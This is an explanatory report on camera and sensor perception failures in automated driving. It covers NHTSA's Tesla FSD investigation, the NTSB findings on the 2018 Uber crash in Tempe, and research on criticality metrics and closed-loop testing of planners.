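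Tesla was due to answer by 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the driver alerts. At the start of December 2026 there was still no public sign of a recall, a decision to close the case, or Tesla's answers. The answers may never become public in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier reply, so the agency published no version of it.

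### Lost signal or misread image

When a camera-based system fails to detect a car ahead in fog or glare, the cause may lie in the camera or in the software. If the car's contrast is below the sensor noise, or the sun has saturated the pixels where the car should appear, the information is missing from the image and better training cannot recover it. The remedies are a different kind of sensor, a better camera or a lower speed. If the car is faintly visible in the image but the network fails to detect it, more training on foggy scenes could help.

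The planner receives data showing an empty road in either case, and the published facts do not show which of the two happened. "Never detected" fits both. "Lost track of" is slightly more informative, because the system must have detected the vehicle at some point. The signal may have faded as the fog thickened, but tracking software can continue to assume for a while that a car is there after its image fades. Dropping the car too early would be a software error, even if the image had become useless.

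Two of NHTSA's requests could help to separate the causes. First, NHTSA asked for the maximum distance at which the system detects an object and the maximum distance at which it classifies one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If FSD still detected objects at nearly the usual distance in fog but could classify them only when much closer, the signal would evidently be reaching the software. If both distances shrank together, a weak signal would be the more likely explanation, though an overcautious detector could have the same effect. Second, NHTSA asked for video from the crashes, including versions without the software's annotations. Attentive people could watch the unannotated video and press a button when they saw the vehicle ahead. Engineers could also retrain a network on such scenes, as Li and colleagues did with distorted photographs. If neither people nor a retrained network could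 find the vehicle, the camera would be at fault.

Tesla has said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare, according to the document in which NHTSA closed the earlier phase of its investigation. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. That could preserve faint differences that processing discards, so it might well help with a veil of scattered light. But it could not recover information from a pixel that the sun has saturated, or contrast that fog removes before the light reaches the lens.

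### If the sensors disagree

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. The company cites cost as one reason, but Musk also argues that additional sensors make a car less safe. Electrek (2025) quotes a post in which he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and wrote that this ambiguity increases risk. In private messages that Electrek later published, he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice, and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal.

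His question has an answer, and it depends on how reliable each sensor is at that moment. Suppose that one stretch of road in a thousand has a stopped car on it. The radar reports a stopped car and the camera reports nothing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the car is real are

prior odds × P(radar report | car)/P(radar report | no car) × P(no camera report | car)/P(no camera report | no car),

provided that the two sensors err independently. Let the radar detect 95% of stopped cars. A coarse radar also reports one on 1% of empty stretches, because of signs and bridges, and a precise radar does so on 0.01%. The camera misses 1% of stopped cars in clear air and 90% in dense fog, and it reports a car on 1% of empty stretches in both. These invented figures give the following chances that a car is really there:

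| | Coarse radar | Precise radar |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.1% | 9% |
| Dense fog | 8% | 90% |

In clear air, the car should rely mostly on the camera. In fog, the camera's failure to detect anything is very weak evidence that the road is clear, so a warning from a precise radar should easily outweigh it. Musk's objection is partly right for the coarse radar, because about eleven in twelve of its warnings in fog would be false, and braking hard for each one would itself cause crashes. But an 8% chance of a stopped car is eighty times the usual risk and a good reason to slow down.

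The calculation also shows that the cameras still need monitoring when a car has a second sensor. Software that failed to detect the fog would use the clear-air row and dismiss a warning that was 90% likely to be right.

Waymo's robotaxis in the United States combine cameras with lidar and radar. The company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, grants that people drive with eyes alone and that cameras are sensible for matching human performance or assisting a driver. According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, he argues that for cars much safer than people, "weak sensing" makes progress level off too early. He regards the three sensors as complementary because each measures something the others cannot. On cost, Electrek (2026) reports his reply that each of Waymo's six generations of hardware has been drastically cheaper than the last.

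Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, as Tesla does in the opposite one. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which a Waymo car reacted to a pedestrian whom its cameras had apparently missed. The videos show that the other sensors sometimes help. But Waymo selected the videos, so they can't be used to estimate how often those sensors help or how often they cause needless braking.

### How people drive in fog and glare

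People also crash when they cannot see. The US Federal Highway Administration estimates that about 38,700 crashes and over 600 deaths occur in fog each year. This is roughly 16 deaths per thousand crashes, more than twice the ratio for all crashes recorded by US police. Like the Tesla figures, these do not include the distance driven in such conditions, so they do not show the risk per mile.

*Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* (Redelmeier and Raza, 2017) provides a better comparison for sunlight. It covers 6,962 patients who had crashed in daylight, and compares the weather at the time and place of each crash with the weather at the same hour and place a week earlier and a week later. The risk of a life-threatening crash was 16% higher in bright sunlight. This figure covers all bright sun, not only dazzle, and Redelmeier and Raza suspected that drivers misjudge speed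 and distance in such light. People may also drive more on sunny days.

A driver's main defence in fog is to slow down, and the evidence on whether people do this well is mixed. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, found that people in a driving simulator drove faster as the scene became foggier, apparently because a low-contrast scene seems to move more slowly. Pretto and colleagues (2012) disputed this in *Foggy perception slows us down*. The earlier simulation reduced contrast equally at all distances, while real fog hides distant things more than near ones. When Pretto and colleagues simulated realistic fog, people overestimated their speed and slowed down.

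But slowing down may not be enough. Under the same assumptions about reaction and braking, a driver who can see 60 metres ahead can stop in time only from about 73 km/h or less. A driver who slows from 100 to 80 km/h in these conditions probably feels careful but would still hit a stationary car.

It is therefore uncertain whether people driving without automation would have avoided the nine crashes. The drivers in those cars did not prevent them, but they were supervising, perhaps inattentively, and people who are steering look at the road differently. A person has some advantages over a fixed camera, such as a sun visor and the ability to move their head. The clearest advantage is the ability to notice poor visibility, which is what the alleged defect concerns. An attentive driver can hardly fail to notice thick fog, even if they then drive too fast in it. The networks that now match or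 beat people on many distorted photographs were not tested on that ability.

### Waymo's crash record

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The figure comes from Waymo's own analysis. It is strong evidence about overall safety on the roads where the cars operate, but it does not measure how well they perceive things in fog or glare.

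Much of the difference could come from behaviour rather than perception. Human drivers sometimes drink, get tired or look at a phone, problems that Waymo's software doesn't have, and the software can keep to speed limits consistently. The company also chooses which cities its cars drive in and can suspend the service in bad weather, when people often still have to commute. The comparison also depends on how closely the human drivers' routes and hours match those of Waymo's cars, and on minor injuries being reported equally often for both. The figure cannot settle the dispute with Tesla, because the two companies' cars differ in much more than their sensors, and a human supervises FSD in the cars that NHTSA is investigating.

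An average over all conditions can also hide a serious weakness in a rare one. Suppose a fleet drives 99% of its miles in good visibility, where it has 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. On the remaining 1%, it has eight times as many as human drivers, whose own crash rate is the same in both conditions. The fleet's overall crash rate would be 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.179 of the human rate, which is again 82% lower. There is no reason to think Waymo's cars do this badly in fog, but ruling it out would require crash rates for both the cars and human drivers in each type of visibility.

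## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: changing labels and lost predictions

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing, when a Volvo running experimental driving software from the ride-hailing company Uber hit her at 63 km/h and killed her. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's records. The evidence is therefore far better than for Tesla's crashes, where public evidence does not show what the software detected in the seconds before each impact.

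### The last six seconds

The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. Each label and forecast held until the next one replaced it. The timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds to impact | Label | Predicted path | The car |
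|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | Continues at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Plans a gentle slowdown for a right turn ahead |
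| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continues |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown, at 65 km/h |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator turns the wheel and takes control |

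The radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away. The car needed about 21 metres to stop at the hardest braking the road surface allowed. The software therefore had plenty of time, but it forecast no conflict for more than four seconds and never labelled her a pedestrian.

### How the forecasts went wrong

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on its label. For example, it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software ignored the earlier positions whenever the label changed. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.

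A simple tracker makes it easy to calculate the cost of losing the history. Suppose it measures a person's sideways position every Δ*t* = 0.1 seconds, with a typical error of σ = 0.2 metres, and fits a straight line to the results. With *n* positions, the typical error in the sideways speed is

σ_v = (σ/Δ*t*) √(12/(*n*(*n*² − 1))).

| Positions kept | Time covered | Error in sideways speed | Resulting error in a forecast 3 seconds ahead |
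|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | No estimate | – |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2.8 m/s | 8.5 m |
| 4 | 0.3 s | 0.9 m/s | 2.7 m |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 0.19 m/s | 0.6 m |

Herzberg was walking at roughly 1.7 metres per second. After a full second, this tracker would clearly detect that she was crossing. With only two positions, it could not distinguish crossing from standing still, and every change of label would return it to the first row. Radar could not easily supply her crossing speed, because it directly measures speed only along its line of sight, and she was moving almost at right angles to that line.

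*CANMOT* (2026) describes the Kalman filter as a common design for trackers in automated driving. The filter predicts each object's next position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. A new filter often starts with a speed of zero and a wide margin of uncertainty. If the planner uses only the best estimate, a walking person with no tracking history will then appear to be standing still.

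Two approximate positions of the pedestrian were enough to forecast the collision nearly four seconds ahead. The NTSB places her about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation 5.6 seconds before impact, and just inside the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. The lane widths put the second position about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was moving across the road at about 1.8 metres per second. A straight line through the two points puts her about 13 metres from the kerb at impact, within the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres.

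The lost history explains only part of the failure. The label stayed at "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, long enough to estimate her speed, but the software treated unknown objects as stationary. The label was "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds, and for nearly all of that time the software forecast that she would travel along the left lane. It evidently gave more weight to how a bicycle was expected to move than to how she was moving. A steady but wrong label might therefore not have saved her. The discarded history probably did most harm between 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, when the label changed repeatedly.

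### No allowance for people outside crossings

The software also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it could still use a person's observed speed to forecast a path across the road, but only while it continued to label them a pedestrian.

The NTSB is not entirely clear about why the software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that did not account for people crossing elsewhere. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing at that location, which concerns the forecast, not the label. If the location did influence the label, better images of Herzberg might not have corrected it.

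Uber could have foreseen that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this. The training course also included such encounters.

### The delay before braking

The software finally recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but then held back braking for one second. Uber had introduced this pause because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert. If maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision after the pause, the software would not apply it merely to reduce the speed of impact.

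Besides the pause, the software limited how quickly braking could build up. Deceleration could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds. The car was about 22 metres from her at this stage. If it had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have been travelling at over 50 km/h when it reached her. Uber quadrupled the build-up limit after the crash, and with that change the speed would have been below 40 km/h.

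The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off in automated mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

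### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance began six seconds before impact and ended about one second before.

The car entered the straight stretch of road 74 metres from the point of impact, 3.9 seconds before the crash. The agency calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight. This estimate seems cautious, because the car needed less than a third of the 74 metres to stop.

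Uber had made this inattention more likely to happen and less likely to be noticed. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and about five months before the crash the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the video, though it had still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the preceding year. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB lists Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

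The perception failure still matters despite this ranking. Uber put an operator in the car because it expected its unfinished software to fail, and a driverless car would have had nobody to take over.

### Whether noise played a part

Neither NTSB document attributes the changing labels to sensor noise. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip, the sensors had last been calibrated five days before the crash, and the night was dry. But working sensors still produce some noise, and the investigators did not measure it or rerun the classifier on cleaner data, so the evidence does not show whether noise played a role.

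Distance may have contributed at first. The lidar detected Herzberg from about 99 metres, and the NTSB gives its range only as over 100 metres, so few of its beams would have hit her. At 48 metres, about four times as many should have hit her, but the label changed to "bicycle" at roughly that distance, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The evidence about darkness better supports the claim that people see more than machines in poor conditions. In the recordings from the forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, when she is less than 40 metres away. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car slowly along the road in the same lighting and reported seeing a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from almost 200 metres. But the officer presumably knew what to look for, and the recordings may be worse than the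 images the software received. The car also had lidar, which works in the dark and supplied every label after the first.

A more ordinary explanation is that a woman pushing a bicycle resembles two categories. If the two categories' scores are nearly equal, a small variation from noise or from the changing angle of the bicycle can reverse their order.

Uber's rule would have made even modest instability in labels harmful. Suppose a classifier gives an object its usual label in a fraction *p* of images and a single alternative in the rest, independently from image to image. The label then changes between successive images with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.9 this is 18%, so at ten images a second the tracker would lose its history nearly twice a second. Noise that barely reduced accuracy in a laboratory test could therefore stop a vehicle from forecasting motion. The Tempe records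 show how dangerous unstable labels can be in such a design, but they do not show that noise caused the label changes.

### Keeping the history when the label changes

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than four seconds left. The new version also included other changes, so the test does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

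One solution is to store motion and category separately. *Disjoint Tracking Classification*, an example from the Stone Soup tracking library, gives each object a position, a speed and a list of category probabilities, such as 0.2 for bicycle, 0.3 for car and 0.5 for bus. New evidence about the category changes the probabilities without erasing the speed.

Designers still have reasons to use the label in tracking. According to *Multiple Object Detection and Tracking in Panoramic Videos for Cycling Safety Analysis* (2024), a tracker that ignored categories could confuse different kinds of object passing close to each other. The paper's modified tracker matches a detection only to an object in the same category or a neighbouring one (bicycle and motorcycle are neighbours, for example). People and vehicles also move differently. *DINO-CoDT* (2025) assumes constant velocity for cars and trucks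 but allows pedestrians and bicycles to turn and accelerate. When the label changes, a tracker can change such assumptions and still carry over the object's position and speed.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, takes an intermediate approach. According to Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, the system runs a pedestrian filter and a bicycle filter on the same object at once, so that tracking continues if the label switches between the two. It does the same for passenger cars and large vehicles. But the default settings appear to allow matches only within three groups: unknown objects, vehicles, and a group of pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. Herzberg's labels moved between all three, so this tracker might also have lost her history. It estimates the speed of unknown objects but doesn't pass it on by default.

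Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, for version 2.0.0, adds a setting for whether each detector's labels are reliable enough for the tracker to use. It also sends the planner the lidar points that come from obstacles of any type. These points can reveal an obstacle that the classifier cannot identify, but they do not include its speed. In Tempe, the points alone would have shown that something was in the road, but not that it was about to enter the car's lane.

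## A test for which objects matter to a planned manoeuvre

In Tempe, Uber's software disregarded unknown objects outside the car's path, which was in effect a rule about which objects matter. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) derives a much more cautious rule from traffic law and the physics of braking. The rule is intended for testing, so that engineers know which objects a perception system has to detect and which it may miss without harm.

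### Objects that limit the safe actions

They define an object as irrelevant if it does not limit the safe actions available to the vehicle, even after allowing for all uncertainties. A safe action is a path and speed that the vehicle can physically follow and that obeys the traffic rules on avoiding collisions. Suppose a van is far behind in another lane. The perception system can safely miss it if, whatever the van does next, the car can brake, speed up or change lanes as freely as if the van were not there.

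Under this test, an object matters if it rules out at least one otherwise safe action, even one the vehicle does not plan to take. The test is therefore broader than checking whether an error would make one planned manoeuvre unsafe. Mori and colleagues deliberately left the planner out because a test built around one planner is valid only for that planner.

Mori and colleagues consider one other vehicle at a time and assume the worst about everything unknown. They assume that the automated vehicle takes 1.5 seconds to react, does the most dangerous thing its tyres allow during that time, and then behaves correctly. The other vehicle is assumed to behave as dangerously as its tyres allow throughout. They set the limit of grip at 10 metres per second squared in every direction, and the braking that the automated vehicle can count on at 7 metres per second squared, which cars reach even on wet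 roads. They assume no knowledge of the lanes, so they measure distance along the straight line between the two vehicles.

### From traffic rules to distances

Each vehicle's direction of travel determines which rules of German traffic law could apply. The other vehicle is relevant if it fails the condition for any situation that might arise.

| Situation | The other vehicle is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
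| The automated vehicle is following it | The automated vehicle can stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly |
| It is following the automated vehicle | It can stop in time even if the automated vehicle brakes fully, after first gaining speed if it was too slow |
| The two are moving towards each other | The automated vehicle can come to a standstill before the other reaches it |
| The two are moving apart | The same holds even if the other reverses direction |
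| The automated vehicle might merge in front of it | The automated vehicle can change lanes and match its speed without hindering it |

For the first situation, let *d* be the distance between the vehicles after subtracting their sizes, *v*₁ the speed of the automated vehicle and *v*₂ the speed of the one ahead. With reaction time τ, grip limit *a* and guaranteed braking *b*, the vehicle ahead is irrelevant if

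*d* + *v*₂²/(2*a*) − *v*₁τ − ½*a*τ² − (*v*₁ + *a*τ)²/(2*b*) > 0.

The second term is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking as hard as possible. The next two add up to the distance the automated vehicle covers before it reacts, and the last is its own braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then.

If both vehicles are travelling at 130 km/h, everything within about 187 metres ahead is relevant. The two-second gap that road authorities commonly recommend is 72 metres. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the automated vehicle accelerates at the limit of grip until it reacts, which hardly any car can do at motorway speed. If the automated vehicle held its speed instead, the distance would be 82 metres.

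Mori and colleagues applied their conditions to 348,000 vehicle positions from drone recordings of German motorways. Relevant vehicles were up to about 250 metres away when the automated vehicle was following another, and up to 400 metres in the other situations. The second figure is probably limited by the recordings, which show only 420 metres of road. For two vehicles approaching each other at 130 km/h, the same assumptions give a relevant distance of nearly a kilometre and imply that the other vehicle accelerates to about 450 km/h. The rule uses no map, so a crash barrier between them would not change the result.

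Even 250 metres is demanding, because it is the full lidar range in a public dataset made for motorways. A vehicle with such a sensor could not detect everything that the rule requires.

### A pedestrian, a cyclist and a longer horizon

The reasoning behind the motorway rule also works in town, although the rule itself does not cover pedestrians. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, reacts after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 6.9 metres before braking and 13.9²/(2 × 6) = 16.1 metres while braking, so it stops in about 23 metres. This takes 0.5 + 13.9/6 = 2.8 seconds, in which a pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second covers 5.6 metres.

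Anyone within 5.6 metres of the car's path over the next 23 metres could therefore get in front of it before it stops. On many streets that includes everyone on the nearer pavement and people coming out of their front doors.

Some manoeuvres commit the car for longer. Using the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry might take five seconds, during which the car covers 69 metres at constant speed. A cyclist at 5 metres per second also travels much further than a pedestrian in the same time. In the table, the relevant area is a strip along the path of a two-metre-wide car, and the table covers only people who approach from the side.

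| | Length of path | Reach on each side | Relevant area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, pedestrian | 23 m | 5.6 m | about 300 m² |
| Emergency stop, cyclist | 23 m | 14 m | about 690 m² |
| Five-second manoeuvre, pedestrian | 69 m | 10 m | about 1,530 m² |
| Five-second manoeuvre, cyclist | 69 m | 25 m | about 3,610 m² |

The last area is twelve times the first. The strip's length and width both grow with time, so doubling the horizon can nearly quadruple the area. With one person per 100 square metres of street, the count would rise from three people to 36 if all of them were on bicycles.

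The woman at the kerb thirty metres ahead is just outside the first area, because the car could still stop before reaching her if she stepped out now. Half a second later she is inside it, because the car could no longer stop in time.

### Relevance depends on uncertain percepts

To draw these areas, the software needs to identify the woman as a pedestrian and estimate where she is and how fast she could move. The areas could be much smaller if it could also predict what she intends, since most people on a pavement stay there. But her class, position and speed come from the perception system, and any forecast of her intention is based on them. If the classifier labels her a waste bin, the rule treats her as irrelevant and excludes the most dangerous error from the errors that matter. If the system misses her altogether, the rule can't be applied to her.

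Mori and colleagues avoid this circularity by using recordings that include the true positions and speeds, which a vehicle on the road does not have.

An object's class also matters because it determines how the vehicle has to behave. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, found 39 categories in German traffic law that call for different behaviour. Mistaking a tree for a pole may be harmless, but mistaking a person for a pole may be critical, and mistaking a child for a dog is worse than the reverse. The paper identifies only two categories that could serve as a cautious fallback when the exact one is uncertain, so a vehicle usually cannot handle uncertainty by choosing a safer label.

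A worst-case rule can avoid most of the circularity by treating every unidentified object as the fastest thing it could be. The rule then requires only that the object be detected and located, but it marks a great many objects as relevant.

### How many objects each rule marks

In *SURE-Val* (2023), the same three researchers extend their motorway rule to city streets and test it with a network that predicts how traffic will move. The network's predictions were as good without the supposedly irrelevant objects as with them, which suggests that the rule had not discarded anything important. However, the rule could discard only 10% of objects. The test also covered only one network and one dataset, and an average over many predictions could hide a rare case in which a discarded object mattered.

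In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues compared the motorway rule with several others on 5.46 million objects in simulated traffic, much of it leading up to crashes. They also trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict which objects are critical.

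| Rule | Marked objects that were critical | Critical objects that the rule marked |
|---|---|---|
| Short time to collision at current speeds | 99% | 8% |
| Motorway rule of Mori and colleagues | 8% | 80% |
| Random forest | 93% | 94% |

Another rule in the comparison marked nearly every object, and 8% of those were critical, the same share as for the motorway rule. In these scenes, the motorway rule was therefore hardly better than marking objects at random. It also missed a fifth of the critical objects, which a worst-case rule should never do. But Gamerdinger and colleagues tested it far from the motorways it was written for, and they used their own labels because no standard definition of "critical" exists.

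Those labels also have a weakness, because one of the two methods behind them draws a circle around each pedestrian with a radius equal to her current speed multiplied by the time considered. A woman standing still at the kerb therefore gets a circle of zero radius. For their separate pedestrian rule, Gamerdinger and colleagues sensibly assume a fast walk of 2.8 metres per second whatever the measured speed. By their labels, 96% of the pedestrians that this rule marked were critical, but it found only 45% of the critical ones.

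The random forest looks like the best compromise, but it still missed about one critical object in 17. It also received each object's true class, size and speed from the simulator. A vehicle would have to estimate these itself, so the test would still depend on the vehicle's own perception. Gamerdinger and colleagues also adjusted the forest's decision threshold on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should.

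### Filtering detections by criticality

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, proposed that the vehicle itself use each object's relevance. They supplemented the detector's usual confidence threshold with a criticality score, which combines an object's distance, whether its path crosses the car's, and the time to a collision.

Their first idea was to drop detections of low criticality, in case irrelevant objects disrupt the planning. The second was to keep every detection of high criticality, even one with low confidence, so that the car would not ignore a possible bus right in front of it. They tested both on ten 20-second recordings of real traffic. They measured how far the planner's forecast of the car's own position over the next four seconds differed from the forecast it made when given the true objects. The table gives the results for a detector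 called REG.

| | Median difference | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 22.7 | 79.0 |
| Also dropping detections of low criticality | 9.0 | 43.8 |
| Also keeping all detections of high criticality | 27.3 | 81.4 |

Dropping uncritical detections more than halved the median for REG. For a second detector, FCOS3D, the mean fell only from 4.10 to 4.08. Ceccarelli and Montecchi chose the criticality threshold that gave the best result on the same ten recordings. A threshold of zero would have changed nothing, so the best threshold could not make the score worse and was almost certain to improve it. A test on new recordings would be more convincing.

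Keeping all critical detections made the score slightly worse, because many of them were objects that did not exist. In one scene, though, it restored a bus that the confidence threshold had removed, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one. The measure counts a needless detour and a path through a bus in the same way, as deviations, so it cannot show whether the extra caution was worth the false alarms. Ceccarelli and Montecchi suggest lowering the required confidence as criticality rises, which seems a sensible compromise, but they did not test it.

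The filter is also vulnerable to the errors it is meant to control, because it computes criticality from the detector's own estimates. If the detector places a nearby car too far away, the filter may remove that car.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Instead of sorting objects into relevant and irrelevant, engineers can ask how much each error would cost. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand. For an object ahead at constant speed, this is

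braking = Δ*v*²/(2(*R* − Δ*v* τ)),

where Δ*v* is the speed at which the car is closing in, *R* the distance and τ the delay before braking, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h that notices a stationary person at 30 metres has to brake at 3.7 metres per second squared. If it notices her at 20 metres, 0.7 seconds later, it needs 6.1, which is close to an emergency stop.

The test rates a false detection by how much speed the car would lose to needless braking. In one recording, a non-existent object stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The car would not have braked hard at any moment, but it would have lost 26 km/h in total.

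On two public collections of recorded drives, between 65% and 93% of perceptual errors fell below the criticality thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose. This supports the view that most perceptual errors are harmless, though the share depends on the thresholds. They also had to drop strict worst-case assumptions and assume that other vehicles accelerate and brake only about as hard as people typically do, because using the physical limits would have marked nearly all objects as collision risks.

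Other scores include more factors. The one in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first version 2020) covers an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage a collision could do. *EPSM* (2025) adds errors in lane detection, since a misplaced lane can change which objects are critical, but warns that such a score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. Location also matters. In the simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of a perception failure reduced safety more in free driving than at an intersection.

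The severity of possible mistakes can also guide the choice of a label while the car is driving. Liu, Kamale and colleagues tested this in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) on ten kinds of German traffic sign, with random pixel noise and low resolution that improved as the car approached. They estimated how likely each label was and assigned a severity to each possible mistake. Their software then chose the label with the lowest average severity over the worst 10% of outcomes, instead of the most likely label.

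Suppose the classifier gives the woman at the kerb a 75% chance of being a waste bin and a 25% chance of being a pedestrian. If the software answers "bin", the worst 10% of outcomes all involve a pedestrian whom the car ignores. If it answers "pedestrian", the worst outcome is that the car slows down for a bin. Under this method, the software would therefore choose "pedestrian", even though the classifier rates a bin as three times as likely.

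In the traffic-sign test, this method led to the correct driving action nearly 20% more often than choosing the most likely label. When images were noisy, it often chose the sign for construction work, for which the car slows down and drives cautiously. The method is useful for handling noise because it can work even when the classifier is wrong, but it needs realistic probabilities, which the 2018 Tübingen networks did not reliably give in noise.

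### High detection scores and collisions

Standard detection scores don't reflect these differences in how harmful errors are. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) at the self-driving company Five AI searched for perception errors that score very well but still cause a crash. They tested two planners in a simulator, using five traffic scenarios in which all the other road users were cars.

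Their program first removed one car at a time from the planner's input to find which omissions led to a collision. It then looked for the shortest omission that still led to one. Finally, it made random changes, restoring detections and adding small position errors, and kept each change that raised the score if the simulated car still crashed.

In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough. The other 389 detections were present, and the sequence scored 0.98 out of 1. Most of the sequences the program found scored higher than 99% of the results from BEVFusion, a leading detector of the time, on real recordings. The score averages over all objects and moments, so hundreds of good detections outweigh one error at the wrong time. In some sequences, the errors also moved a car's reported position a little further each time,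 which misled the tracking software.

Lane following was harder to disrupt. There the best-scoring sequence that still caused a collision reached only 0.81 and included 148 missed detections.

Such sequences may be very rare on the road. When Sadeghi and colleagues changed them slightly at random, most of the collisions soon disappeared while the scores stayed high. But they could not calculate the combined probability of all such sequences, so they could not show that it was low enough. Before the search, they had tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario caused no collision, but a system with a failure rate of about 3% could still pass that test.

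### Tests in closed-loop driving

In an open-loop test, software responds to a recording, and its mistakes have no effect on what comes next. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car carries out the software's decisions, which affect what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results of both kinds for eight planners. Overall open-loop scores put the planners in much the same order as closed-loop results, with a correlation of 0.90. For the part of the score that counts collisions, the correlation was only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight planners.

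Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, describe a case where the two kinds of test gave opposite results. Extra training raised a planner's open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but its collision rate in closed-loop driving rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The training had rewarded the whole planned path, while the car carried out only the first half second before planning again. Each plan began slightly too fast, which hardly affected the score, but the excess speed built up as the car repeatedly replanned.

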